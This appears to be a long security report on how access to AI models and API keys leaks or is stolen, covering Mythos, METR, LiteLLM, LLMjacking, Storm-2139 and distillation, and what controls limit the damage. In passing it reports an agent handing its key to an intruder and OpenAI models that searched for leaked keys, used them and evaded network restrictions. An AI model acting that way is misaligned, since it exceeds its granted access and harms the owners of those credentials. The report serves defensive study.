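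Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Hackread noted that the company had not named the vendor. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* reported that Anthropic had also not confirmed how widely the group had used the system, how long the access lasted or whether anyone had found vulnerabilities with it. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, but nothing public confirms or refutes this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) responds to different incidents, in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during evaluations.

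### Earlier leaks of an API and of weights

Unlike the Mythos group, which tried to stay hidden, a group of artists publicly shared their access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in November 2024 while testing it before its release. They put up a web page where anyone could make videos with the model. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and objected that testers needed the company's approval before sharing what they had made. The assumption that only testers would use their access failed. OpenAI's servers apparently accepted the page's requests because they arrived under the artists' access.

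This leak involved access to an API, and OpenAI ended it within hours by suspending early access, which also cut off testers who had taken no part in the protest. Visitors to the page kept the videos they had made but could not make more. The leak did little lasting harm, partly because Sora was released to the public the following month and partly because the leaked version was the one the artists had been using, which had safeguards.

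Meta could not do the same with LLaMA, a family of language models it released to researchers in February 2023. It sent the weights to applicants it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted a public download link. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not undo the leak, because users were already sharing the files directly between their computers and the weights ran on any suitable machine without contacting Meta. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so keeping the original weights secret would soon have mattered little.

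A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024, when an unfamiliar language model appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had distributed to early customers. Mistral didn't try to force its removal, and people continued to download it.

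Both leaks of weights involved models well below the frontier of 2026, and the developers could treat them as minor. A comparable leak today could be far more serious, because a customer's employee who leaks the weights leaks the model's full capabilities. This risk is one reason developers prefer to give external evaluators an API, and evaluators seldom hold weights. The Sora and Mythos cases suggest that using an API helps only if someone notices the sharing. OpenAI could act the same day because the artists announced that they had shared their access, whereas the Discord group hid its use and kept its access for at least two weeks.

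### What deters people from sharing

A person thinking of passing on access has something to gain, such as a friend's gratitude, attention for a cause or the satisfaction of curiosity. They also risk a penalty. A deterrent works on a calculating person if:

(chance of being identified) × (loss if identified) > gain from sharing

Non-disclosure agreements and the threat of losing future access increase what a tester stands to lose by sharing without permission. Named seats, which give each person a separate login, and watermarked copies raise the chance that a tester who does so is identified. Neither kind of measure does much without the other, because testers are unlikely to be deterred unless they could be identified and have something to lose.

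Non-disclosure agreements suit professional evaluators best. An organisation such as METR depends on developers' trust for all its work, so the loss of trust after a breach could hurt it far more than a lawsuit. A contract can't easily deter people who want publicity, as the artists did, and the limits on what they could publish were among their complaints. An agreement also binds only the person who signs it, so the developer can use it to hold the original sharer to account, if it can find them, but not the people they shared with. The people who downloaded LLaMA from the leaked link had never applied to Meta, and there is no sign that the other members of the Discord channel had any agreement with Anthropic or its vendor.

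Named logins help the developer find who shared access. If ten testers each have their own login, the developer can trace unusual use to one of them and suspend that login while the other nine keep working. With named logins and a log of which requests came from the public page, OpenAI might have been able to cut off only the protesters. Underhill also recommends detailed logs to spot unusual activity by users and vendors. But a login identifies only its owner, who may not be the person using it. If the contractor's worker in the Mythos case lent a named login to friends, the log would have recorded the friends' website requests as the worker's own. Named logins still deter sharing because owners know it will be traced to them, and a shared account of the kind Hackread describes removes that deterrent.

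The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the file, but this didn't prevent the leak. A developer that gives each recipient a different watermark can tell whose copy has leaked. Mensch knew that the source was an early customer's employee, although he didn't say whether he learned this from the watermark. The employee may not have known about the mark, in which case it could help an investigation but couldn't deter anyone. To deter leaks, developers have to tell recipients that their copies are traceable, but this also gives a determined leaker a reason to try to remove the mark. Meta could have used the same technique for LLaMA, and nobody has publicly established who posted the link to that model.

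Losing future access or business is a serious threat to suppliers. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after a breach at the company, according to Tom's Hardware. Mercor was the victim of a theft and had not taken part in sharing, but other vendors can see that a developer may leave over lax security, whoever is at fault. The threat is weaker for individuals. A worker on a short contract may care little about whether their employer keeps a client, and a volunteer who already feels exploited may be glad to leave.

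Fear of losing access can also influence behaviour in a way that developers would not want. The Discord group apparently had this fear, and it made members careful about what they typed. It may have kept them from trying the model's most dangerous abilities, which would be a benefit, but it also left Anthropic's monitoring with less to detect.

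## Theft of credentials from evaluators and their suppliers

Penalties and named logins may deter a tester from sharing access, but they have no effect on a thief who takes a key without the tester's knowledge. METR's August post gives the fullest public account of such a theft from an external evaluator, and describes two incidents. In March 2026 someone stole one of METR's API keys, and in May attackers searched its public systems for a way in. METR investigated with its security consultants and concluded that the attackers saw no sensitive information in either incident. There is no public sign that anyone has taken a privileged key from METR.

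Four developers provided unreleased models for the risk report that leads METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. A thief who got into the right part of METR might have reached those models, so METR was an attractive target that spring.

### The key METR lost in March

The stolen key belonged to METR's general account, which gave access only to public models. A METR researcher was running AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks, on a personal server rented from Amazon. To reach the agents, the researcher set up a web application behind a Google login. An AI model had written much of the application's code, which had a "fail-open" flaw, meaning that when the login check stopped working, the application let everyone in instead of blocking access. The application gave no warning, and the server was open to the internet for several days.

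METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for AI projects that might hold keys. If so, the attacker may not have targeted METR specifically. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of public model access, or roughly $28,600 a day. The models' developer had given METR the credits, so that figure is the commercial value of the usage, not a direct loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

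METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. Its researchers routinely use very large numbers of tokens, and their work with unreleased models had accustomed them to odd error messages, including rate-limit errors that don't reflect high usage. Not every user of its internal dashboard could see data on rate-limited requests. Finally, METR wasn't paying for the tokens and couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key, so only the rate limit and the time until revocation restricted the thief's usage.

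A theft the month before shows how much detection depends on the victim's normal usage. According to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026), a thief used a three-person Mexican company's key to run up an $82,314 bill for Google's Gemini models in 48 hours. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) puts the company's usual spending at about $180 a month. A business that size would find it hard to miss a cost of $41,000 a day. METR's thief spent less per day, and an evaluation could easily have explained the spending. Free credits help independent testers afford their work, but they also remove the bill, which would have been the simplest way to notice the theft.

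Once METR's staff realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They revoked all the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on the server, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Calif, METR's security consultant, confirmed the findings and carried out its own assessment. METR then clarified its rules about putting credentials on machines it does not own, introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

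METR calls the theft a near-miss, although its consequences were limited. The researcher had no access to METR's two sensitive categories, which include keys to private models and to models without safeguards, so the thief could find only an ordinary key. METR's separation of sensitive from ordinary access helped limit the harm. But the faulty login check was unrelated to the researcher's permissions, and a colleague with a privileged key could have made the same mistake. METR had to clarify its rules afterwards, which suggests that the earlier rules might not have prevented such a mistake.

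### The attack on METR in May

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR saw them use AI agents heavily to search its public systems for weaknesses. They also tried to get through its login services and to trick staff into giving up credentials. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

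During the same period, METR had a flaw in its own public site for displaying transcripts of agents at work. The site accepted read-only database queries and restricted them to published material, but a bug made it possible to get around the restriction and read unpublished results. METR intended the database to hold only results from non-sensitive models, which would have limited the damage, but it had accidentally included some sensitive model data.

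An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took the interface offline and paid the researcher a bounty. The attackers had also briefly tried this interface, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything that was not public. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find and exploit the bug, pick out the right files and download them without causing a single error message. METR had taken the interface down in its first response to the attack, then put it back a few days later without having noticed the bug. The attackers did not try it again.

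The exposed material was model output, so reading it would not have let anyone query the models. It could still have revealed how an unreleased model performed or what its hidden reasoning looked like. METR counts this incident as a near-miss too. The attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, had examined the one interface through which they could have reached confidential transcripts. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems.

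This account comes from METR's own investigation, which a consultant paid by METR checked in part. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. METR depends on developers' trust, so it has reasons to play down a breach, but it volunteered several embarrassing details, including the restored interface.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The thief in March found METR's key on a server that one of its own researchers ran. Attackers can also reach evaluators and vendors by tampering with software before those organisations download it. In 2026 attackers did this twice to LiteLLM, an open-source program for sending requests to many companies' models in a single format. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM supports more than 100 models and is present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data. An organisation that compares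 models from several developers would find such a program useful, and the program may then hold its keys to all of them.

The first attack began with a different tool, Aqua Security's Trivy, which scans software for vulnerabilities. In early March a group called TeamPCP obtained credentials from the Trivy project. Aqua discovered the intrusion and replaced its secrets but missed some, so the attackers kept their access, according to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026). On 19 March the attackers published an infected version of Trivy, which collected credentials from the automated systems that companies use to build, test and release software.

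One of those systems belonged to LiteLLM. The attackers could use its credentials to publish any version of LiteLLM, according to Trend Micro, and on 24 March they released two that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Trend Micro concludes that a security scanner in an automated release system has the same access as the tools that publish the software, so a company has to protect both equally well.

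Estimates of the harm differ, which matters to anyone deciding whether to replace their keys. By most accounts, the malicious versions were available for less than an hour. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while Xakep reports that the attackers stole secrets from 434,000 automated build systems in about 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK found that the stolen data, which included keys for AI providers, could give access to more than 2,500 organisations. Another company, Hudson Rock, linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains.

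SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) analysed the data row by row and reached a different view of the timing. It found that 95% of the affected organisations had been exposed before the LiteLLM versions appeared, and that those 40 minutes came at the end of a five-day collection. This fits the release of the infected Trivy on 19 March. A company that checked only for installs of the bad LiteLLM versions could therefore have wrongly concluded that its keys were safe.

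Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed that it was among thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, a second hacking group, Lapsus$, also claimed responsibility and posted samples of what it said was stolen data. The samples referred to Slack messages and support tickets, and included two videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI systems talking with its contractors. Mercor's spokesperson would not say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

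Those samples contained no model keys, but data from the breach helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other major laboratories were reconsidering theirs. Stopping work with a supplier does not recover information that thieves already have.

### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it began signing its packages so that users could check where they came from, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, to publish releases. On 21 October an attacker nevertheless published a malicious version, which stayed on the main public site for Python software for less than two hours. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so there may be far fewer victims.

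The day after the attack, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the company behind LiteLLM suspected a recently patched vulnerability. The company later traced the attack to a configuration file, published on 27 May, that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes the company's analysis as saying that staff had marked the exposed keys for revocation, but "key revocation did not occur for the master key."

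On 10 October, 136 days after the exposure, an attacker used the master key to get into the tool. The tool held a token, or access credential, for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that person's rights. The attacker used it to take control of every LiteLLM code repository and then obtained the tokens of two engineers.

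The protection added after March might still have stopped the release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release together, and the attacker used both engineers' tokens to do so. Checking signatures didn't protect users either, because the malicious package had passed through LiteLLM's own release process and carried a valid signature.

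The malware searched for cloud logins, the files in which coding agents such as Codex and Claude keep their credentials, and the provider keys stored in LiteLLM gateways. It may not have found any such keys, and no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. But about four and a half hours after the release appeared, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said that this matched "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts and leave the owners with the bill. A thief may therefore gain access to models through a login that wasn't issued for that purpose, if the account has permission to run them.

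The two attacks on LiteLLM share a cause. Aqua in March and LiteLLM in May each discovered an exposure and began to deal with it, but left at least one credential working. The shared cause does not show that the same people were responsible. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

### How often keys leak and how soon someone tries them

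Researchers can count the API keys exposed on public websites and in public code, but these counts are hard to turn into a leak rate. In March 2026, The Daily Perspective reported that Truffle Security had found 2,863 Google API keys on the public internet that still worked. Estimating a leak rate would require knowing how many Google keys exist and how long each one had been exposed. Such scans also miss keys stolen from private servers, as happened at METR, so 2,863 is a minimum for one provider.

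Two cases from 2025 are more informative about privileged access because the keys worked on models that the public could not use. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an employee of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed secrets, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including an unreleased version of Grok and models that appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but when it contacted xAI's security team on 30 April, the key still worked.

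Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published the second key on 13 July 2025. It gave access to at least 52 of xAI's models, the newest of which was four days old, according to Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (2025). Caturegli notified Elez and the code soon disappeared from GitHub, but the key continued to work, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. LiteLLM made the same mistake the following year.

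It is not publicly known whether anyone misused either xAI key. Neither came from an external evaluator, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models could just as easily publish its keys by accident.

Exposed credentials can remain valid after their owners believe they have replaced them. In August 2026 a company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had long since changed the secrets stolen from it in March. Xakep reports that he checked them and found that nearly all still worked. Beaumont described the company as one of the largest American technology companies. The table lists the three cases with dates.

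| Credential | What the owner knew or did | Latest date it is known to have worked |
|---|---|---|
| xAI employee's key (KrebsOnSecurity) | GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025 | 30 April 2025, 59 days after the warning |
| Large US technology company's secrets (Xakep) | The company said it had replaced them | August 2026, about five months after the theft |
| LiteLLM master key (The Vanguard USA) | Staff removed the file and marked the key for revocation | 10 October 2026, 136 days after the exposure |

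The table shows that large, technically skilled companies can fail to revoke keys even after a warning. It cannot show what is typical, because an owner who revokes a key within minutes does not make the news.

Measuring how soon thieves try a key requires keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, ran such an experiment in 2026 with nearly two million requests to AI services, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. His prompts contained decoys, including keys for Amazon's cloud, web addresses and links to private code. He sent each decoy in only one request to one provider, so if anybody later used it, he knew which request had leaked it.

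Moore found signs of compromise at three or more companies that host models. Attackers reused hundreds of the Amazon keys, some within hours, to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's service. They looked for stored data, tried to turn on AI models and created new users to keep their access. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore inferred that somebody was copying the data where it entered the provider's systems.

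He also compared identical requests to the same model through different resellers, which are intermediaries that pass a customer's requests to a host. He concluded that certain resellers recorded prompts and passed them to people who then used the decoys. Hundreds of misused keys is a tiny share of nearly two million requests, but that average understates the risk to customers of the bad providers. It also doesn't measure how likely a thief was to try an Amazon key, because not every request contained one.

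In the same experiment, systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The visits show that the laboratory's systems used the contents of requests in a way the customer probably had not expected, but they do not prove that the laboratory kept the prompts, since a program could follow a link as the request arrives.

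Evaluators normally query an unreleased model through its developer, so the resellers in Moore's study pose little direct danger to a privileged key. The risk is greater when the same team tests publicly available models through a cheap host and a prompt contains a credential. Moore recommends that organisations run models on their own machines where they can, or deal directly with a major provider.

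Moore's result and the October attack on LiteLLM both indicate that thieves may try a stolen credential within hours. Attackers took longer to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's own software, but still began within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. Itai Goldman of the security company Miggo said in the article that the flaw let an attacker target the gateway directly, without credentials. Organisations that used the gateway had at most a day and a half to install the fix before attacks began. METR's three weeks and xAI's two months are far too long by this standard.

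### AI agents that hold keys

To do useful work, an AI agent needs credentials such as a key to query a model or a token to edit code. Anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get them. When the attacker reached a METR researcher's server in March, they asked one of the agents for its API key, and it revealed the key. The failed login check let the attacker talk to the agent, and the theft succeeded because the agent could read the key and nothing stopped it from passing the key on. With an ordinary program, the attacker would have had to find another flaw to extract the key.

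Agents can also leak credentials when nobody asks for them. LiteLLM found that in some situations Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a user's GitHub token in the text of a response. If an organisation logs responses, anyone who can read the log can then use the token. Help Net Security reported this as the likely source of the stolen tokens in the October attack, before the company traced the break-in to the master key. The finding matters for evaluators in either case, because they routinely keep transcripts of agents at work and might share them more widely than they would share a key.

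The same habit makes Moore's experiment relevant to agents. Moore deliberately put decoys in his prompts, but an agent may send keys without being instructed to. If it reads a configuration file during a task, the file's contents, including any keys, can go to the model's provider in the next request. A host or reseller that records prompts would then have the keys too.

Models may also search for keys themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on misaligned behaviour by its models and a framework for disclosing such cases. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, writes that the models searched for leaked keys and used them, uploaded data publicly and got around network restrictions. A few reported cases cannot show how often a model would do this in an external test, but they do establish that a model may find and use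 an exposed key while working on a task, with no criminal purpose.

This complicates the work of external evaluators, who run unreleased agents with tools and sometimes internet access. If a team tests one developer's agent on a machine that also holds a key to another developer's model, the agent may have the opportunity and ability to use that key. A machine used for a dangerous-capability test therefore needs protection from the model as well as from outsiders. METR said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that it would publish a more detailed account.

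## What stolen model access has been used for

People have used stolen model access to get free computing, to resell the access, to obtain content the model would normally refuse to produce, to copy the model's abilities, and to satisfy curiosity. A single case often involves several of these purposes, because people who buy stolen access have their own uses for it. Most of the evidence comes from companies that could read the prompts or the traffic.

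### Free computing

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking, which Wiz applied to the October attack on LiteLLM. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described the attack that prompted the term. The intruders took cloud credentials from a server with a known security flaw and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models. Their software could test a credential against ten AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's own. It determined what each credential allowed without sending any model a real question, so an owner watching for odd prompts would have seen none at that stage.

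Brucato put the possible cost to the victim at more than $46,000 a day. The calculation takes an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens for Claude 2, a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each region of Amazon's cloud, and a thief who uses four regions around the clock:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This estimate is a calculated worst case that assumes no spending cap, not a bill anyone actually received. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for thieves who used the newer and more expensive Claude 3 Opus.

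The usage Sysdig recorded was much more uneven. It saw a few hundred requests on most days, but 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024, out of just over 85,000 in several months. A stolen credential could therefore cost its owner very little for weeks and then a great deal within hours. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, mentions a victim in Sysdig's report who owed $30,000 after three hours, a rate of $240,000 a day. The thieves who used METR's key and the Mexican company's key ran up far less per day. Sysdig's estimates are plausible for a thief working at full speed, but a poor guide to what a typical theft costs.

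Stolen access costs the account's owner money, and Brucato points out that a thief who uses up the account's limit also shuts the owner out. For an external evaluator, this could waste much of a short testing period. SecureBio had a week with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints, so a thief running at the rate limit for two days would have used up more than a quarter of that time.

### What the users asked for

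Sysdig could read the prompts on accounts that logged them. About 95% were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of these conversations were sexual. About 80% of the prompts were in English and 10% in Korean. Some users had the model extract text from images, mainly adult material, and one asked for help with a puzzle.

A student at a Russian university used a stolen Amazon account for a degree project, a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Amazon restricts its services in Russia because of the war in Ukraine, so the student may have had no lawful way to buy the same access. Sysdig thinks such restrictions have created a market for stolen accounts among people who would otherwise be ordinary customers.

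Most of these prompts are trivial compared with the weapons and cyberattacks that worry developers, but the sample overrepresents careless thieves. Some attackers checked for prompt recording and avoided accounts that had it, and others turned it off, so Sysdig could read only what the rest typed. Someone with a serious criminal purpose has more reason to check, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how many such people there were.

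Evaluators' accounts are more attractive to thieves than they might seem, because a thief who avoids accounts with recorded prompts would want one under zero data retention.

Sysdig also saw attackers enable models that the account's owner never had. Amazon requires customers to request access to each model, but it approves many requests automatically, and Brucato calls the requirement "more of a speed bump" than a security measure. An entitlement stops an attacker only if the account holder cannot change it, as with Anthropic's separation of Fable from Mythos.

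### Resale

Brucato found signs that the attackers meant to sell access. Their requests carried traces of an open-source relay program. It receives requests from many people and forwards them with whichever credentials its operator has collected, so buyers never see the credentials themselves. According to Sysdig, buyers include people banned by AI companies and people in sanctioned countries.

A relay makes revocation and tracing less effective than they are against a lone thief. Revoking a key removes only one of the reseller's many credentials, and the customers may notice nothing. The developer's logs show the account's owner, who is a victim, rather than the reseller's customer who typed the prompt. If a privileged key got into a reseller's pool, strangers with no technical skill could be using it within the hour. The extra traffic would, however, make the theft easier to notice than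 quiet use by one person.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented resale business sold access to Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models for business customers who meet Microsoft's criteria. In late July 2024, Microsoft staff found that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025.

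Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia over the network it calls Storm-2139. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the filing to 19 December 2024. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, gives the fullest account of the scheme. It alleges that the defendants took API keys from several Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and built two tools: a simple web application for making images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and a relay that forwarded each request under a stolen key. The scheme's customers therefore needed neither a key nor programming skills.

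Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. The providers often charged for different levels of service. The same relay program apparently appears in this case and Sysdig's first case, but anyone can download it, so this is not evidence that the same people were involved.

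Microsoft's explanations of how the group got the keys differ slightly. Microsoft has said publicly that the defendants collected keys that customers had left exposed on public sites. In the complaint, it says that it does not know how they obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in data from breaches. Most of the group's keys were probably exposed ones, but the complaint does not rule out that some were stolen outright.

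Users made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexually explicit, violent or hateful, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. But three of the seven users described in the complaint do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

The stolen keys evidently came with Azure's ordinary filters, because the users had to find ways around them. Microsoft says it has since closed the gaps. Only customers Microsoft has approved get full control of the filters, and they can also have it stop storing their prompts, which it otherwise keeps for up to 30 days to detect abuse. If the group had obtained a key from a customer with both permissions, it would have met no filters and left Microsoft much less evidence. Investigators could still have traced some of the images, because Microsoft attaches data to each one recording its origin.

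Microsoft brought claims under laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and the court let it seize a website that the group depended on. *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, by Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, announced the seizure on 10 January 2025. Once the court papers were public, members of the network began to blame one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others sent the lawyers tips. One anonymous email claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published a screenshot of the email but did not confirm the number, and the sender may have been a rival.

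The tips helped Microsoft name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft dropped its claims against a fifth person, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

As of July 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, its list of cases, recorded the seizure but no judgment or arrest. Entries for two other cases report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt, so Microsoft would probably have added an arrest in this one. The claims against the four remain allegations. Microsoft says it cut off the group's income, which may well be the lawsuit's main result, since the named defendants live outside the United States.

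### Copying a model's abilities

A rival developer can use access to a model to train its own. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with the model.

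| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

These accounts were opened under false pretences, so no keys were stolen, but the supply chain was much like Storm-2139's. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the laboratories bought access from resellers who ran large numbers of accounts through relays. One reseller had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

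If the 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over the 24,000 accounts, each account would have had fewer than 700, which would look unremarkable on its own. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for huge volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a few abilities. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

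Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, which rest on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation undermines them. The post gives no measurement of how much the three laboratories' models gained.

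An evaluator's key could be more useful to such a laboratory than thousands of ordinary accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to get Claude to write out or reveal its reasoning, and some evaluators routinely receive the raw chain of thought. A single key could also handle the volume of a large campaign. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, and using the earlier example's rate limit of 200,000 tokens a minute and price of $20 per million tokens, a campaign the size of DeepSeek's would take 25 hours and cost $6,000. MiniMax's would take about 90 days and cost $520,000, which is less than METR's thief used in three weeks.

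A model distilled through a stolen key can still be used after the key is revoked. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, and a model trained on the answers of a helpful-only version would presumably have even fewer. It would still be less capable than a stolen copy of the weights, since distillation passes on only part of what the original can do. Anthropic says people most often opened fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, and it has tightened its checks on all three. The abuse of security research programmes is a particular concern here because they closely resemble external testing.

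### The recorded cases compared

The Discord group that used Mythos Preview said it did so out of curiosity, and the artists who opened Sora to the public did so in protest. The table lists these two cases alongside the thefts and the fraudulent accounts.

| Case | Type of access | Route | Use made | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts observed by Sysdig, 2024 | Public models | Stolen cloud credentials | Mostly role-play, with signs of resale | Not measured |
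| Storm-2139, 2024 | Partly restricted service with ordinary filters | Customers' API keys, many left exposed | Resale, and sexual and hateful images | Unknown start, noticed in late July 2024 |
| Sora, November 2024 | Unreleased model with safeguards | Testers shared their access | Video-making by the public | Hours |
| xAI employee's key, 2025 | Private and unreleased models | Published on GitHub | Not publicly known | Key still worked 59 days after a warning |
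| Claude distillation, reported February 2026 | Public models | Fraudulent accounts and resellers | Training rival models | MiniMax's caught while running |
| METR, March 2026 | Public models | Key taken through an exposed application | About $600,000 worth of usage | Three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted model | A contractor's access | Simple websites | At least two weeks |
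| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Users' cloud accounts | Tampered software | Checking which models the accounts could run | Malicious version online for under two hours |

Misuse after a key theft is common. Sysdig recorded a tenfold rise in requests from LLMjackers during July 2024, Microsoft kept finding stolen keys after revoking the first, and thieves tried some of Moore's decoys within hours. These findings don't show how often stolen keys are misused.

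Most of the eight cases also involved models that anyone could buy or that many businesses could apply for. Only the Sora, xAI key and Mythos Preview cases involved models that ordinary customers could not use, and no serious harm is known to have resulted from those three. None of the eight is a reported theft of a key to a helpful-only model.

None of the eight cases involved a key to a model without safeguards, and the rarity of such keys would explain this. Most thieves collect whatever keys they come across, and almost all keys are ordinary. If one key in 10,000 opens a model without safeguards and thieves take keys at random, the chance that 1,000 thefts would include no such key is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. Finding none in eight cases is therefore expected, even if evaluators guarded their keys no better than other people do.

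The other explanation is that such thefts have happened and the people who know have kept quiet. The public learned of all three cases involving restricted models from outsiders: the artists, KrebsOnSecurity and Bloomberg. An evaluator that lost a helpful-only key would have to tell the developer, but both would have reasons not to tell anyone else. METR's decision to publish its own losses is unusual. The key's owner may not know about the theft, especially with free credits and zero data retention, and a text answer about a pathogen or an exploit contains nothing like the data that helped Microsoft trace its images.

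Rarity is the better explanation when thieves take keys at random, as in most of the known thefts. It is much weaker when an intruder picks an evaluator for the access its keys give, as the hackers who targeted METR in May may have done. Such an intruder would have no reason to sell access through a relay or run up a bill, which is how most of the other thefts were discovered.

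## Controls that limit a leaked credential

An intruder who wants an evaluator's privileged access has to obtain a credential, get the developer's server to accept it, and use it for long enough to matter. Evaluators and developers can make each step harder. METR's post on the measures it had in place in February 2026 is a detailed public example of the controls that can sit between a researcher's laptop and an unreleased model.

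### From the laptop to the developer

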